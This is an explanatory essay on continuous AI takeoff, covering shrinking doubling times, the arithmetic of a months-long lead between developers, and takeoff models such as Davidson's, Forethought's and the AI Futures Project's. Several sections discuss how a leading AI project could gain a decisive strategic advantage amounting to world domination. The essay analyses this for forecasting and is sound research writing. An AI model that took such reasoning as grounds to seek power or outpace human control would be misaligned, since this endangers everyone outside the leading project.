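# Short final doubling times in continuous AI takeoff and the value of a months-long lead

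## What continuous takeoff means and why a few months' lead might decide it

AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), from the research group AI Impacts, describes it more loosely as AI going from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Guesses about how long this would take range from minutes to centuries. Since at least 2008, people have argued over whether progress would come in one sudden jump or continuously.

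A continuous takeoff, meaning one without sudden jumps, can still become very fast. Suppose some quantity, such as AI capability or the output of the world economy, doubles every few years at first, then every year, then every few months. The time it takes to double at its current pace is its doubling time. Rival AI developers are usually some months apart. Early in the takeoff, a gap like that is a commercial disadvantage for the follower. Late in the takeoff, the same few months might include several doublings, and the leader could then have many times what the follower has, even without a breakthrough. Whether this would happen, and whether it would give the leader power over everyone else, is an open question.

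### Jumps and climbs

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Matthew Barnett's 2020 catalogue, reproduces the usual definition of a discontinuity, which comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. An advance is a discontinuity if it pushes some measure of progress well above what one would have expected from the past. Grace measures its size by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old pace. If a record had been rising by one point a year and a single new system adds ten, that is a ten-year discontinuity. Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI arrives roughly on the path extrapolated from past progress.

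Some readers reasonably objected to the word "continuous", since a curve can be mathematically continuous and still rise almost vertically. Extrapolation also depends on the starting point. A forecaster who projected eighteenth-century technical progress forward would have badly underestimated the progress of the nineteenth century.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to work out than the real thing, so somebody will build the worse version first. The slightly worse predecessor of an incredibly intelligent AI would therefore already transform the world, with almost as much growth and military capability as the real thing. Christiano has been the best-known defender of continuous takeoff since he published the essay, but according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still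 put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

His main opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long expected a single AI system to improve itself until no one could control it. *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021) records Yudkowsky's reactions to the essay and his conversation with Christiano afterwards. Yudkowsky grants that precursors always exist, and gives the example of the first nuclear pile in Chicago, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical. But he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. He points out that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but no space programme. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful, so the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly.

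Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", others say "soft", and many readers took "slow" to mean that the whole process would last longer. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects to the term in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. AI systems help develop more AI throughout a smooth takeoff, so Raemon weakly expects it to finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Mount Everest to show that smooth change can still be steep: every millimetre of the face is close in height to the next, but skiing down it would be dangerous.

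### Christiano's test

Because "slow" is vague, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. By this definition, a takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling first. Barnett adds the case in which world output never doubles in a year.

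AI Impacts looked for precedents for a fast takeoff in this sense by searching estimates of world output back to prehistory for times when the economy doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times as many. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, with no earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though records that old are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was slow by Christiano's test, so a slow takeoff can still involve great upheaval.

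The test limits how the acceleration begins, but it sets no minimum for later doubling times. A simple model from a reply posted under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this. The model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The table shows the results with human output fixed at 100.

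| Year | AI output | World output | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 1.02 |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 1.07 |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 2 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 2,800 | 2.8 |

World output first doubles within a single year between year 0 and year 1. In the four years before that, it rose from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This takeoff therefore counts as slow under the test. Yet by year 3 world output is close to tripling annually, a doubling time of under eight months, and the test allows AI output to grow even faster after that.

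Extending Christiano's pattern further does little to rule out very short doublings. If each doubling may take a quarter as long as the one before, a four-year doubling can be followed by doublings of one year, three months and about three weeks, and each step is equally "slow" by this standard.

The model also shows that a takeoff can fail the test without any jump, simply because its growth rate is high. If AI output grows just as steadily but tenfold a year, world output starts its first one-year doubling when AI is only an eighth as large as the human economy, and no four-year doubling comes first.

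A more basic complaint is that world output may be the wrong thing to measure. Yudkowsky expects it to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends, because he thinks regulation and bureaucracy keep new technology out of the economy for years. He says researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait was paperwork. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also argues against using output as a proxy for takeoff speed, or at least against doing so without caveats. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, instead defines takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. A measure like this tracks what AI can do, whether or not businesses have adopted it. It is probably better for studying leads,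 since a developer's systems might be far ahead long before economic statistics show any effect.

### One winner or several

Being ahead matters because it might give an AI system, or the project that runs it, a decisive strategic advantage. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set the terms for much of this debate. Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* quotes a definition of it as superiority, in technology and otherwise, great enough to "achieve complete world domination". The holder can have this advantage without ever using it. How much superiority is enough depends on the opposition, and the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

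Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, from when a machine reaches the level of a human adult to when one far exceeds all of humanity combined. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

He then compared these lengths with the usual gap between rival projects. For six military and space technologies of the Cold War, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, he estimated that the second superpower trailed the first by one to sixty months. Such gaps, he wrote, are "longer than the duration of a fast takeoff" but "shorter than the duration of a slow takeoff". He first concluded that a fast takeoff would likely produce one winner, because the first project would almost certainly finish before any other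 had begun. In a slow takeoff, several projects would take off at the same time, and one might never get far enough ahead to dominate. A moderate takeoff could go either way.

The view that a fast takeoff produces one winner and a slow takeoff several is an old one. According to a post from the Global Priorities Project, slow takeoffs are likely to preserve something closer to the existing balance of power. Kokotajlo (2019) reports hearing several times that it was unrealistic to imagine a lone AI project exploding past everyone, and he wrote *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* to dispute the comfort people took from that. In a discussion that Katja Grace (2014) hosted in *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, but without them he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

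Bostrom's own account was more complicated than the version that became popular. He observed that if takeoff starts slowly and speeds up, the distance between projects tends to grow, as it does between two cyclists climbing a hill when the one in front goes over the top. In his example, takeoff lasts a year and the second project is six months behind. The leader takes nine months to get from human level to what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and then three more months to finish. It finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Both projects were in takeoff at the same time for six months, but Bostrom still judged that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

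That example depends heavily on the crossover. Grace pointed out in the 2014 discussion that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The leader would pull away only in the last stretch. Continuous takeoff has been paired with several winners because it may last for years, much longer than any likely gap between rivals. But its final doublings may be shorter than that gap, which suggests a single winner.

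Sotala argues that a hard takeoff is sufficient for a quick decisive advantage but not necessary, because a fairly small edge might be enough in a field where attack is easier than defence.

### A lead in months and a lead in doublings

In 2018 a reader commenting on Christiano's essay proposed separating the question of how much of a lead one team needs for a decisive strategic advantage from the question of how much time people have to solve hard problems of alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). Each question can be answered in clock time or in economic doublings, and the two measures can give different answers. The reader imagined someone called Alice, who expects growth to accelerate and big, centralised projects to benefit, but who thinks operators will keep control of their systems fairly easily. Alice has a "fast" view of the lead on both measures. Her view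 on safety is "fast" in clock time, because everything happens so quickly, but "slow" in doublings, because many of them will go by before anyone runs out of time.

How far ahead a lead of a few months puts a developer depends on how fast AI capability doubles. Suppose a follower needs six months to reach the leader's current level. If capability doubles every four years, six months is an eighth of a doubling, and the leader is about 9% ahead. If capability doubles every month, six months is six doublings, and the leader has 64 times the follower's capability.

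Suppose dominance requires an eightfold advantage, or three doublings. If each doubling took four years, a project would need a twelve-year lead, which no AI developer is likely to have, but if each took a month, it would need only three months. Someone can therefore believe that dominance requires a huge advantage, which sounds like the "slow" answer, and still expect an ordinary lead of a few months to be enough.

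Which measure matters more depends on what the leader needs to use the advantage for. Barnett's catalogue mentions "economic time", which adjusts for the rate of growth, and "political time", which adjusts for the rate of social change. These two rates may not rise together. AI research may speed up tenfold while building a factory or passing a law takes about as long as before. A lead of six doublings that lasts six months is therefore a very large advantage in software development, but possibly a small one in work that depends on physical construction.

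Short doubling times alone don't make a few months' lead decisive. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months, but he expects no single project, or small set of projects, to outstrip the rest. In that scenario, the followers speed up along with the leader. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a follower can make six months' worth of progress at the old pace in about eighteen days, and a leader who wants to stay six months ahead must keep ten times as many discoveries to itself.

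Whether a few months' lead would be decisive depends on what is doubling and how many times it doubles in those months when takeoff is steepest. It also depends on whether the lead lasts long enough for the leader to use it, since rivals will be copying the leader and accelerating too.

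## The arithmetic of a lead when doubling times shrink

Many people expect that once AI systems do most AI research, even a small lead will become impossible to close. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists this belief under the "dominance doctrine". On this view, any gap between the leading developer and the others will grow faster and faster. Simple arithmetic shows when that is true.

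Suppose two developers follow the same path of progress, with the follower always L months behind. They have the same chips and staff at each point on the path, and neither learns anything from the other. The leader's advantage is then the progress it made in the past L months, and the ratio between the two developers is the factor by which the leader grew in that time.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

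In steady exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, D. A leader who is L months ahead has doubled L/D times since being at the follower's current level, and so has 2^(L/D) times as much as the follower. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, a three-month lead is worth a factor of about 1.8. The ratio stays the same as long as the pace holds, although the absolute difference keeps growing.

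In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, digital researchers run on the computers they are working to make faster, so every doubling of computing speed halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

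On the simplest curve with shrinking doubling times, output is proportional to 1/(time left), where time left is measured to the date when the curve would reach infinity. If the leader has T months left, a follower L months behind on the same curve has T + L. The leader's output is therefore (T + L)/T, or 1 + L/T, times the follower's. Output doubles when half of the remaining time has passed, so the leader's next doubling takes D = T/2 months. Substituting 2D for T gives a ratio of 1 + L/(2D).

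D here is the actual length of the leader's next doubling, which is about 28% shorter than the doubling time implied by the current growth rate because growth speeds up during the doubling.

The table compares the two formulas for a lead of three months, or 13 weeks.

| Leader's next doubling takes | Leader's multiple of the follower, steady exponential growth | Leader's multiple of the follower, hyperbolic growth |
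|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 8 | 2.5 |
| 1 week | 8,192 | 7.5 |

The choice of formula hardly matters when doublings take a year, but it changes the answer by a factor of more than a thousand when they take a week.

The reason is that the two curves grew at different rates in the past. A steady exponential with a one-week doubling time has doubled every week for all 13 weeks. On the hyperbolic curve, the next doubling takes one week, but the previous three took eight, four and two weeks. Those three add up to 14 weeks, so a follower 13 weeks behind is just short of three doublings behind.

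Large ratios are therefore hard to reach on a hyperbolic curve. L must be 14 times D for a lead of three doublings, and 2,046 times D for a lead of ten. A developer with a three-month lead would be a thousand times ahead only if its next doubling took about an hour.

With steady monthly doublings, a six-month lead gives a 64-fold advantage. If doubling times have instead been halving and the next doubling will take a month, the last two doublings took four months and two months, so the same lead gives only a fourfold advantage. An eightfold advantage would then take a lead of 14 months instead of three.

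Growth can also accelerate more gently. Forethought's paper on intelligence explosions gives the example of a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, the quantity eventually outgrows any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. When the next doubling takes a month, a three-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 4.4. When it takes a week, the factor is about 5,000, close to the exponential figure, because the growth rate three months earlier was only about a tenth lower. The value of a lead therefore depends on both how short the doubling time has become and how recently it was longer.

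### How long a short doubling time has to last

A lead of length L amounts to L/D doublings only if the doubling time has stayed at D for at least L. Until then, part of the lead covers a period when growth was slower, so it amounts to fewer than L/D doublings.

Suppose the leader's doublings shorten, as on the hyperbolic curve, until they take one week, and then stay there. The follower is again 13 weeks behind. When the doublings stop shortening, the leader is 7.5 times ahead. Four weeks later it is 88 times ahead, and after eight weeks it is about 900 times ahead. After 13 weeks the ratio reaches 8,192 and stops rising, because the follower's doublings now take a week as well.

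The leader's advantage therefore grows most after the acceleration has ended, provided the fast growth continues. But the leader must grow 8,192-fold during those 13 weeks. If growth stops after five of the weekly doublings, the ratio peaks at 160, far below the figure in the table.

There is reason to expect doubling times to stop shrinking at some point. Forethought's paper focuses on the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the loop in which an AI system helps produce a better one. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but designing a better way to train it takes months, and developing new chipmaking equipment can take decades. Automation might shorten all of these, but probably not to zero. If the loop has a minimum length and each pass improves the system by a fixed percentage, accelerating growth settles into a fast exponential and later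 levels off. The paper describes this sequence as quite plausible. The value of a lead then depends heavily on how long the fast exponential stage lasts. Researchers use takeoff models to address the separate question of how short doublings become during that stage.

A lead that stays constant in calendar time can still grow in capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, progress from 0 to 1 on a capability index takes 18 months, with about 15 months for the first half and about three for the second. A follower on the same path, three months behind, would be about halfway when the leader finished. With a constant six-month lag, the follower's gap on the index would grow from 0.06 at the start to about 0.7 at the end, according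 to Gan's equations. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts.

The summary of *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with the philosopher, contrasts steady progress, in which a lab that starts a year behind stays about a year behind, with progress that bends sharply upwards, in which the first lab could become "many effective years ahead". An effective year can be read as the progress that a year would have brought at the old pace. Suppose each lab's research suddenly becomes ten times faster, but the follower's speeds up three months after the leader's. Over those three months, the lead grows from three effective months to 30. After the first month it is only 12 effective months, made up of the ten the leader has just gained and the two the follower still needs to reach the point where the leader sped up.

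### What happens when the leader stops growing

One can use a hyperbolic model without believing that capability will become infinite. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, growth rates typically fall long before such a curve reaches infinity, which bends it into an S shape. Hardware, training data or the constraints of a particular kind of algorithm might limit capability.

Once the leader stops growing, the follower reaches the same level L months later, so the leader's advantage is temporary. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about national economies: the first country to reach the limits of technology stops growing, and the others then catch up unless it has used its lead to take control of new resources.

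The advantage also shrinks throughout the window. Suppose the leader stops suddenly after months of weekly doublings. The follower is still doubling every week, so a ratio of 8,192 falls to 512 after four weeks, 8 after ten and 1 after 13. On the hyperbolic curve, if the leader stops when its next doubling would have taken a week, the ratio starts at 7.5 and falls by 0.5 each week. Including the time before the stop when the ratio had already reached four, the leader would be at least four times ahead for a little over nine weeks.

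If the leader slows gradually, the ratio starts to fall even earlier, because it grows only while the leader's percentage growth is higher than the follower's. When the leader approaches the ceiling, the follower may still be on the steepest part of the curve, in which case the gap closes while the leader is still improving.

Shorter doubling times can make the leader's advantage much larger, but under these assumptions they don't make the window longer than L. A developer three months ahead has three months after reaching the ceiling to use its advantage, whether it is 8 times ahead or 8,000 times. The arithmetic leaves out anything the leader might do in that time to stop the follower.

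The dominance doctrine is therefore right about a lead on an accelerating curve, where the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows for as long as the acceleration continues. On a steady exponential that ratio stays constant, and once both reach a ceiling the leader's advantage disappears.

### Which way the assumptions push

Assuming that both developers follow the same curve probably overstates the lead if hardware is improving. A follower reaches each level later, when more chips are available, so it can advance faster than the leader did. In Gan's model, total computing power doubles every six months. If the leader halts and a follower six months behind has the same amount of compute, the follower catches up in 4.4 months instead of six.

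The formulas assume equal inputs. If the leader has more chips, money or skilled researchers, the follower will climb more slowly, so the formulas understate the lead. They overstate it if the follower has more. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is only about an eighth as fast as the leader's at the same capability. The follower is where the leader was six months ago, but it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. On a shared curve, these two times are both L. With unequal inputs they can be very different, and the time needed to catch up determines how long the window stays open.

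Ignoring diffusion makes the lead look larger and longer than it would be. The size of this error depends on how fast ideas spread compared with the length of the lead. Gan assumes, for illustration, that diffusion closes about 11% of the capability gap each month, which by itself would halve the gap in six and a half months. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) gives an illustrative example in which a technology gap takes about five years to halve. Over three months, Gan's rate would close more than a quarter of the gap, while the rate in the RAND example would close only 3 or 4%.

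Diffusion also weakens as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. This is partly why Gan's follower, which initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, takes so long to close the gap with a halted leader. If both developers get most of their progress from the same public discoveries, L may also shrink as research speeds up.

### From a ratio to an advantage in power

The size of a ratio also depends on what one measures. Forethought's paper on intelligence explosions illustrates this with chess. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so the same improvement can look linear in ratings and exponential in the odds of winning. A rating of 3,200 is only 14% higher than a rating of 2,800, but the odds favour the stronger player by about ten to one. Calling an AI "eight times as capable" therefore makes little sense without specifying the scale.

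Even with things that can be counted, such as chips or the AI researchers a developer can run, having twice as many doesn't mean getting twice the results. In Gan's model, four times as much research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability, and eight times as much makes it about 2.8 times as fast.

Small differences in quantity can also go with very large differences in power. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on AI and military competition, gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. The US-led coalition at best about matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, and Iraqi forces had had time to dig in. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people. The essay attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

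## How short the last doublings could be, according to models of takeoff

A few researchers have built quantitative models of takeoff to estimate how short the doublings will get, since no one can measure this in advance. They often borrow from one another, and many of their inputs are guesses.

The models also track different things. Some track AI software (how much a developer can get out of a given stock of chips), some track AI capability (which tasks AI systems can do and how well), and others track world output. A short doubling time for one of these doesn't imply a short doubling time for the others.

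### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was for some time the most detailed model of takeoff. In it, AI capability rises with the effective compute used in the largest training run. Two of the inputs are the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task and the compute needed for AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's median for the first was 10^36 calculations using 2020 algorithms, and his best guess for the second was 10,000 times less. How quickly developers cross that gap depends on their spending, chips and algorithms. AI gradually takes over more of the research on chips and algorithms, which creates a feedback loop.

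Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff of under three months at about 10%, under a year at 25%, under three years at 50% and under ten years at 80%. He called the three-month figure especially shaky. The results also depend heavily on the assumed computing requirement. Lowering its median from 10^36 to 10^31 calculations raises the chance of a takeoff of under a year to about 40%.

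Takeoff is short partly because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, he expects it to have automated at least 20% of AI research, which would make research about 1.3 times as fast, and possibly 40%, which would make it about 1.8 times as fast. The speedup grows as AI takes over more of the research, and in his simulations it shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. If he measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI can do 20% of AI research, to the point when AI can do all AI research, the chance that it finishes within a year falls from 25% to about 10%.

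A 10,000-fold gap is just over 13 doublings of effective compute. In a three-year takeoff, each doubling would take under three months on average, and in a one-year takeoff, about four weeks. The fastest takeoffs probably involve a smaller gap, and so fewer and longer doublings. Davidson also expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and thought it could grow a hundredfold, which means doubling times from about five months down to just under two months.

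These figures describe what AI could do. Davidson expected the economy to adopt it much more slowly. He thought that if AI systems do what their makers intend, going from actually using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in over 95% would take about ten years, compared with about three years for the capability. Businesses are slow to adopt new technology, workers resist it, and people would be cautious about handing over important decisions.

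### What decides whether progress speeds up

Later work focuses on the stage when AI systems do all of the research on AI software. In *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop is the fastest because it requires no physical construction. If it accelerates without the other two, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

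Whether it speeds up depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from a careers advice organisation, frames this as whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same.

Researchers use r for the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that doubling software efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

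The table shows what this implies if the first doubling after full automation takes three months. The last column gives the value of a three-month lead when the leader's next doubling takes a week, assuming both developers follow the same curve.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until a doubling takes one week | Software gain by then | Leader's multiple of the follower |
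|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | never | | |
| 1 | 1 | never | | |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months | 4.8 million | 200 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 9.4 months | 170 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 7.5 months | 47 | 14 |

An r slightly above 1 is enough in theory for progress to accelerate, but software would have to become almost five million times as efficient before a doubling took a week, and it might reach its limits first. If doublings did become that short, a three-month lead would be worth more than with a high r, because doublings would have been short for longer.

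According to 80,000 Hours, estimates based on past research into algorithms suggest that r could be below 1 but that there is a good chance it is above 1.

### How quick and how big

Davidson and Tom Houlden added the limits in their 2025 paper for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their model has three main unknowns. They let r start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, and they assume that software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast when AI takes over the research and that software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches effective limits. As software nears those limits, returns fall and the explosion fades.

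In "How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?", Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden think it about 60% likely that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into less than one year. They give about a 20% chance to more than ten years of progress in less than a year. The recent pace includes gains from growing computing power, so software improvements alone would have to match the combined progress from both.

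If effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, three years of progress is ten doublings. If that progress happened in one year, each doubling would take about five weeks on average, and a three-month lead would put the leader five or six times ahead. If ten years of progress happened in one year, there would be 33 doublings of about 11 days each, and the same lead would put the leader about 300 times ahead. Measured by effective compute, then, Davidson and Houlden think it more likely than not that the shortest doublings will last well under three months. It is much less certain that there will be enough of them to put a leader hundreds of times ahead.

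The limits are probably the weakest input. The researchers estimated them by asking various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, then having others review the guesses. In a discussion under the paper, one of its authors agreed with a reader that the true uncertainty is far greater than the range in the simulations. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely, but it would also allow for some that end sooner.

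### The shortage of computing power for experiments

AI researchers learn a great deal by running experiments, which need chips. A developer that suddenly has a million automated researchers still has the same data centres. If half of a research project's time goes on experiments that extra thinking can't shorten, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the pace.

This also casts doubt on the estimates of r. The numbers of researchers and chips have grown together, so some past gains that seem to come from more researchers may have come from more experiments. If so, r would be lower when researchers multiply and chips don't.

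One reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works for small experiments, but it helps less if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments nearly as large as the best current models, since those models tend to grow as software improves. Another reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose the right ones and learn more from each. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, adds that developers with vast amounts of AI labour can move to research that needs more thought and less computing power.

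A similar objection concerns the parts of research that AI can't do. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people still do the remaining 10% at the old speed, research becomes at most ten times as fast. Very short doublings are still possible, but they would come at the end of the process, after AI has taken over the last few tasks.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the scenario goes from AI that automates coding to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task, in about a year. Factories and robots multiply in the year after that.

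The takeoff model behind the scenario tracked how many times faster AI makes AI research. At the model's median settings, each doubling of that speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, the same ratio as in the table for r = 2. The forecasters assumed the developer's computing power stayed fixed.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this with a new model that has three stages. AI first takes over all of a developer's coding. It then catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", which means choosing directions, picking experiments and interpreting the results. In the last stage, people are no longer needed for AI research, and AI systems improve AI systems. Growing computing power drives progress throughout.

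Research taste is central because computing power for experiments is scarce. Once coding is automated, making it faster helps less and less, because the developer can't run all the experiments its AI systems could write. With better taste, the developer gets more out of each experiment. Taste alone makes progress accelerate only if it improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

With Lifland's settings, improvements in taste alone usually don't make each doubling of the research speed-up shorter than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer, so if the first took three months, the fourth would take just over five. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shrink at least as fast as in the *AI 2027* model. Because computing power keeps growing, many runs without this acceleration still reach superintelligence, but later.

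In the simulations, the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence is 26% in less than a year and 43% in less than three years. The median is about five years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% for under a year and 60% for under three. He raised them mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy, and because research could shift towards work that needs less computing power.

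The model describes AI capability, mainly in AI research, and its creators call the translation into general abilities very rough. Its central case gives little support to doubling times shrinking from months to weeks, though this happens in a substantial minority of the simulations.

The drop from the earlier forecast came mostly from a new way of estimating how fast AI's research taste improves. The forecasters based their estimate on how quickly AI systems had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. This is a reasonable proxy, but it is indirect evidence about a skill that was hard to measure at the time.

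METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises a different input. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The AI Futures Project extrapolated those measurements to predict when AI would automate coding. One parameter in that forecast sets whether the growth in task length speeds up, and METR points out that changing it can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049.

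This criticism concerns the date, but it also matters for the speed of takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's model, runs that automate coding early also tend to accelerate more afterwards. Among those that reach a similar coding milestone in 2027, 35% accelerate faster than the *AI 2027* model's median. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, doubts this connection. He suggests that if coding automation comes late, developers will have accumulated so much computing power that takeoff could be extremely fast.

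### The 2026 revisions

The forecasters have since changed the model twice. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because AI had improved at coding faster than he expected. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Reaching automated coding earlier doesn't by itself shorten the doublings that follow.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds two ways of predicting when AI will automate coding, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates similar to the existing method's. The forecasters also found that the model had left out an important delay, because a better training method does nothing until a developer has trained a new model with it. Adding this delay made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. In the same update,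 Lifland raised his estimates of how fast AI acquires research taste, which has the opposite effect.

One of the three forecasters assigned a 25% probability to a six-month minimum for takeoff, to account for unforeseen delays. In some runs he also set an upper limit of two, five or ten years, because AI could speed up chip production too.

Training time limits how short a generation of AI systems can be, but each generation can bring several doublings. Suppose each generation takes three months and is eight times as good as the last on some measure. The average doubling time is then one month, even though improvements arrive only once a quarter. A developer three months behind the leader would be one generation behind, with systems one-eighth as good on that measure. The time needed for retraining therefore makes the fastest takeoffs less likely, but a short lead can still be important.

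According to the same update, progress so far has gone at about 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That is a good record for a detailed forecast, but it covers only the years before takeoff, when growth in the scenario is relatively ordinary. Kokotajlo wrote at the end of 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. He expected little evidence about takeoff in the following year and thought that disagreements over how to model takeoff mattered more than parameter values.

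### Factories and robots

The equivalent of the software loop for world output is an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. The supply of human workers then no longer limits economic growth.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He uses standard input-output tables for American industry, which record what each industry buys from the others, as he explains in Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*. He considers the result robust to conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and doesn't regard a shortage of raw materials as a hard barrier.

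A simplified example shows why the estimated doubling time is around a year. Suppose an automated economy has machines and buildings worth 18 months of its own output, nothing wears out, and all output goes into building more. The economy then doubles in about twelve and a half months. If its machines and buildings were worth three years of output, doubling would take twice as long.

The usual objection is that physical construction takes time. In the example, if every new plant takes a year to build before it produces anything, the doubling time rises from 12.5 months to about 19. Growth is then considerably slower, but still far faster than anything the world economy has seen. At this pace, a three-month lead isn't worth much.

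Physical doublings could also get shorter. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss an industrial explosion in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and eventually manufacturing becomes precise to the atom. They consider the case for weekly doublings, and argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. Software research has to keep finding new ideas, but a factory that can copy itself can keep growing exponentially without them. Any improvement in the design then shortens the doubling time.

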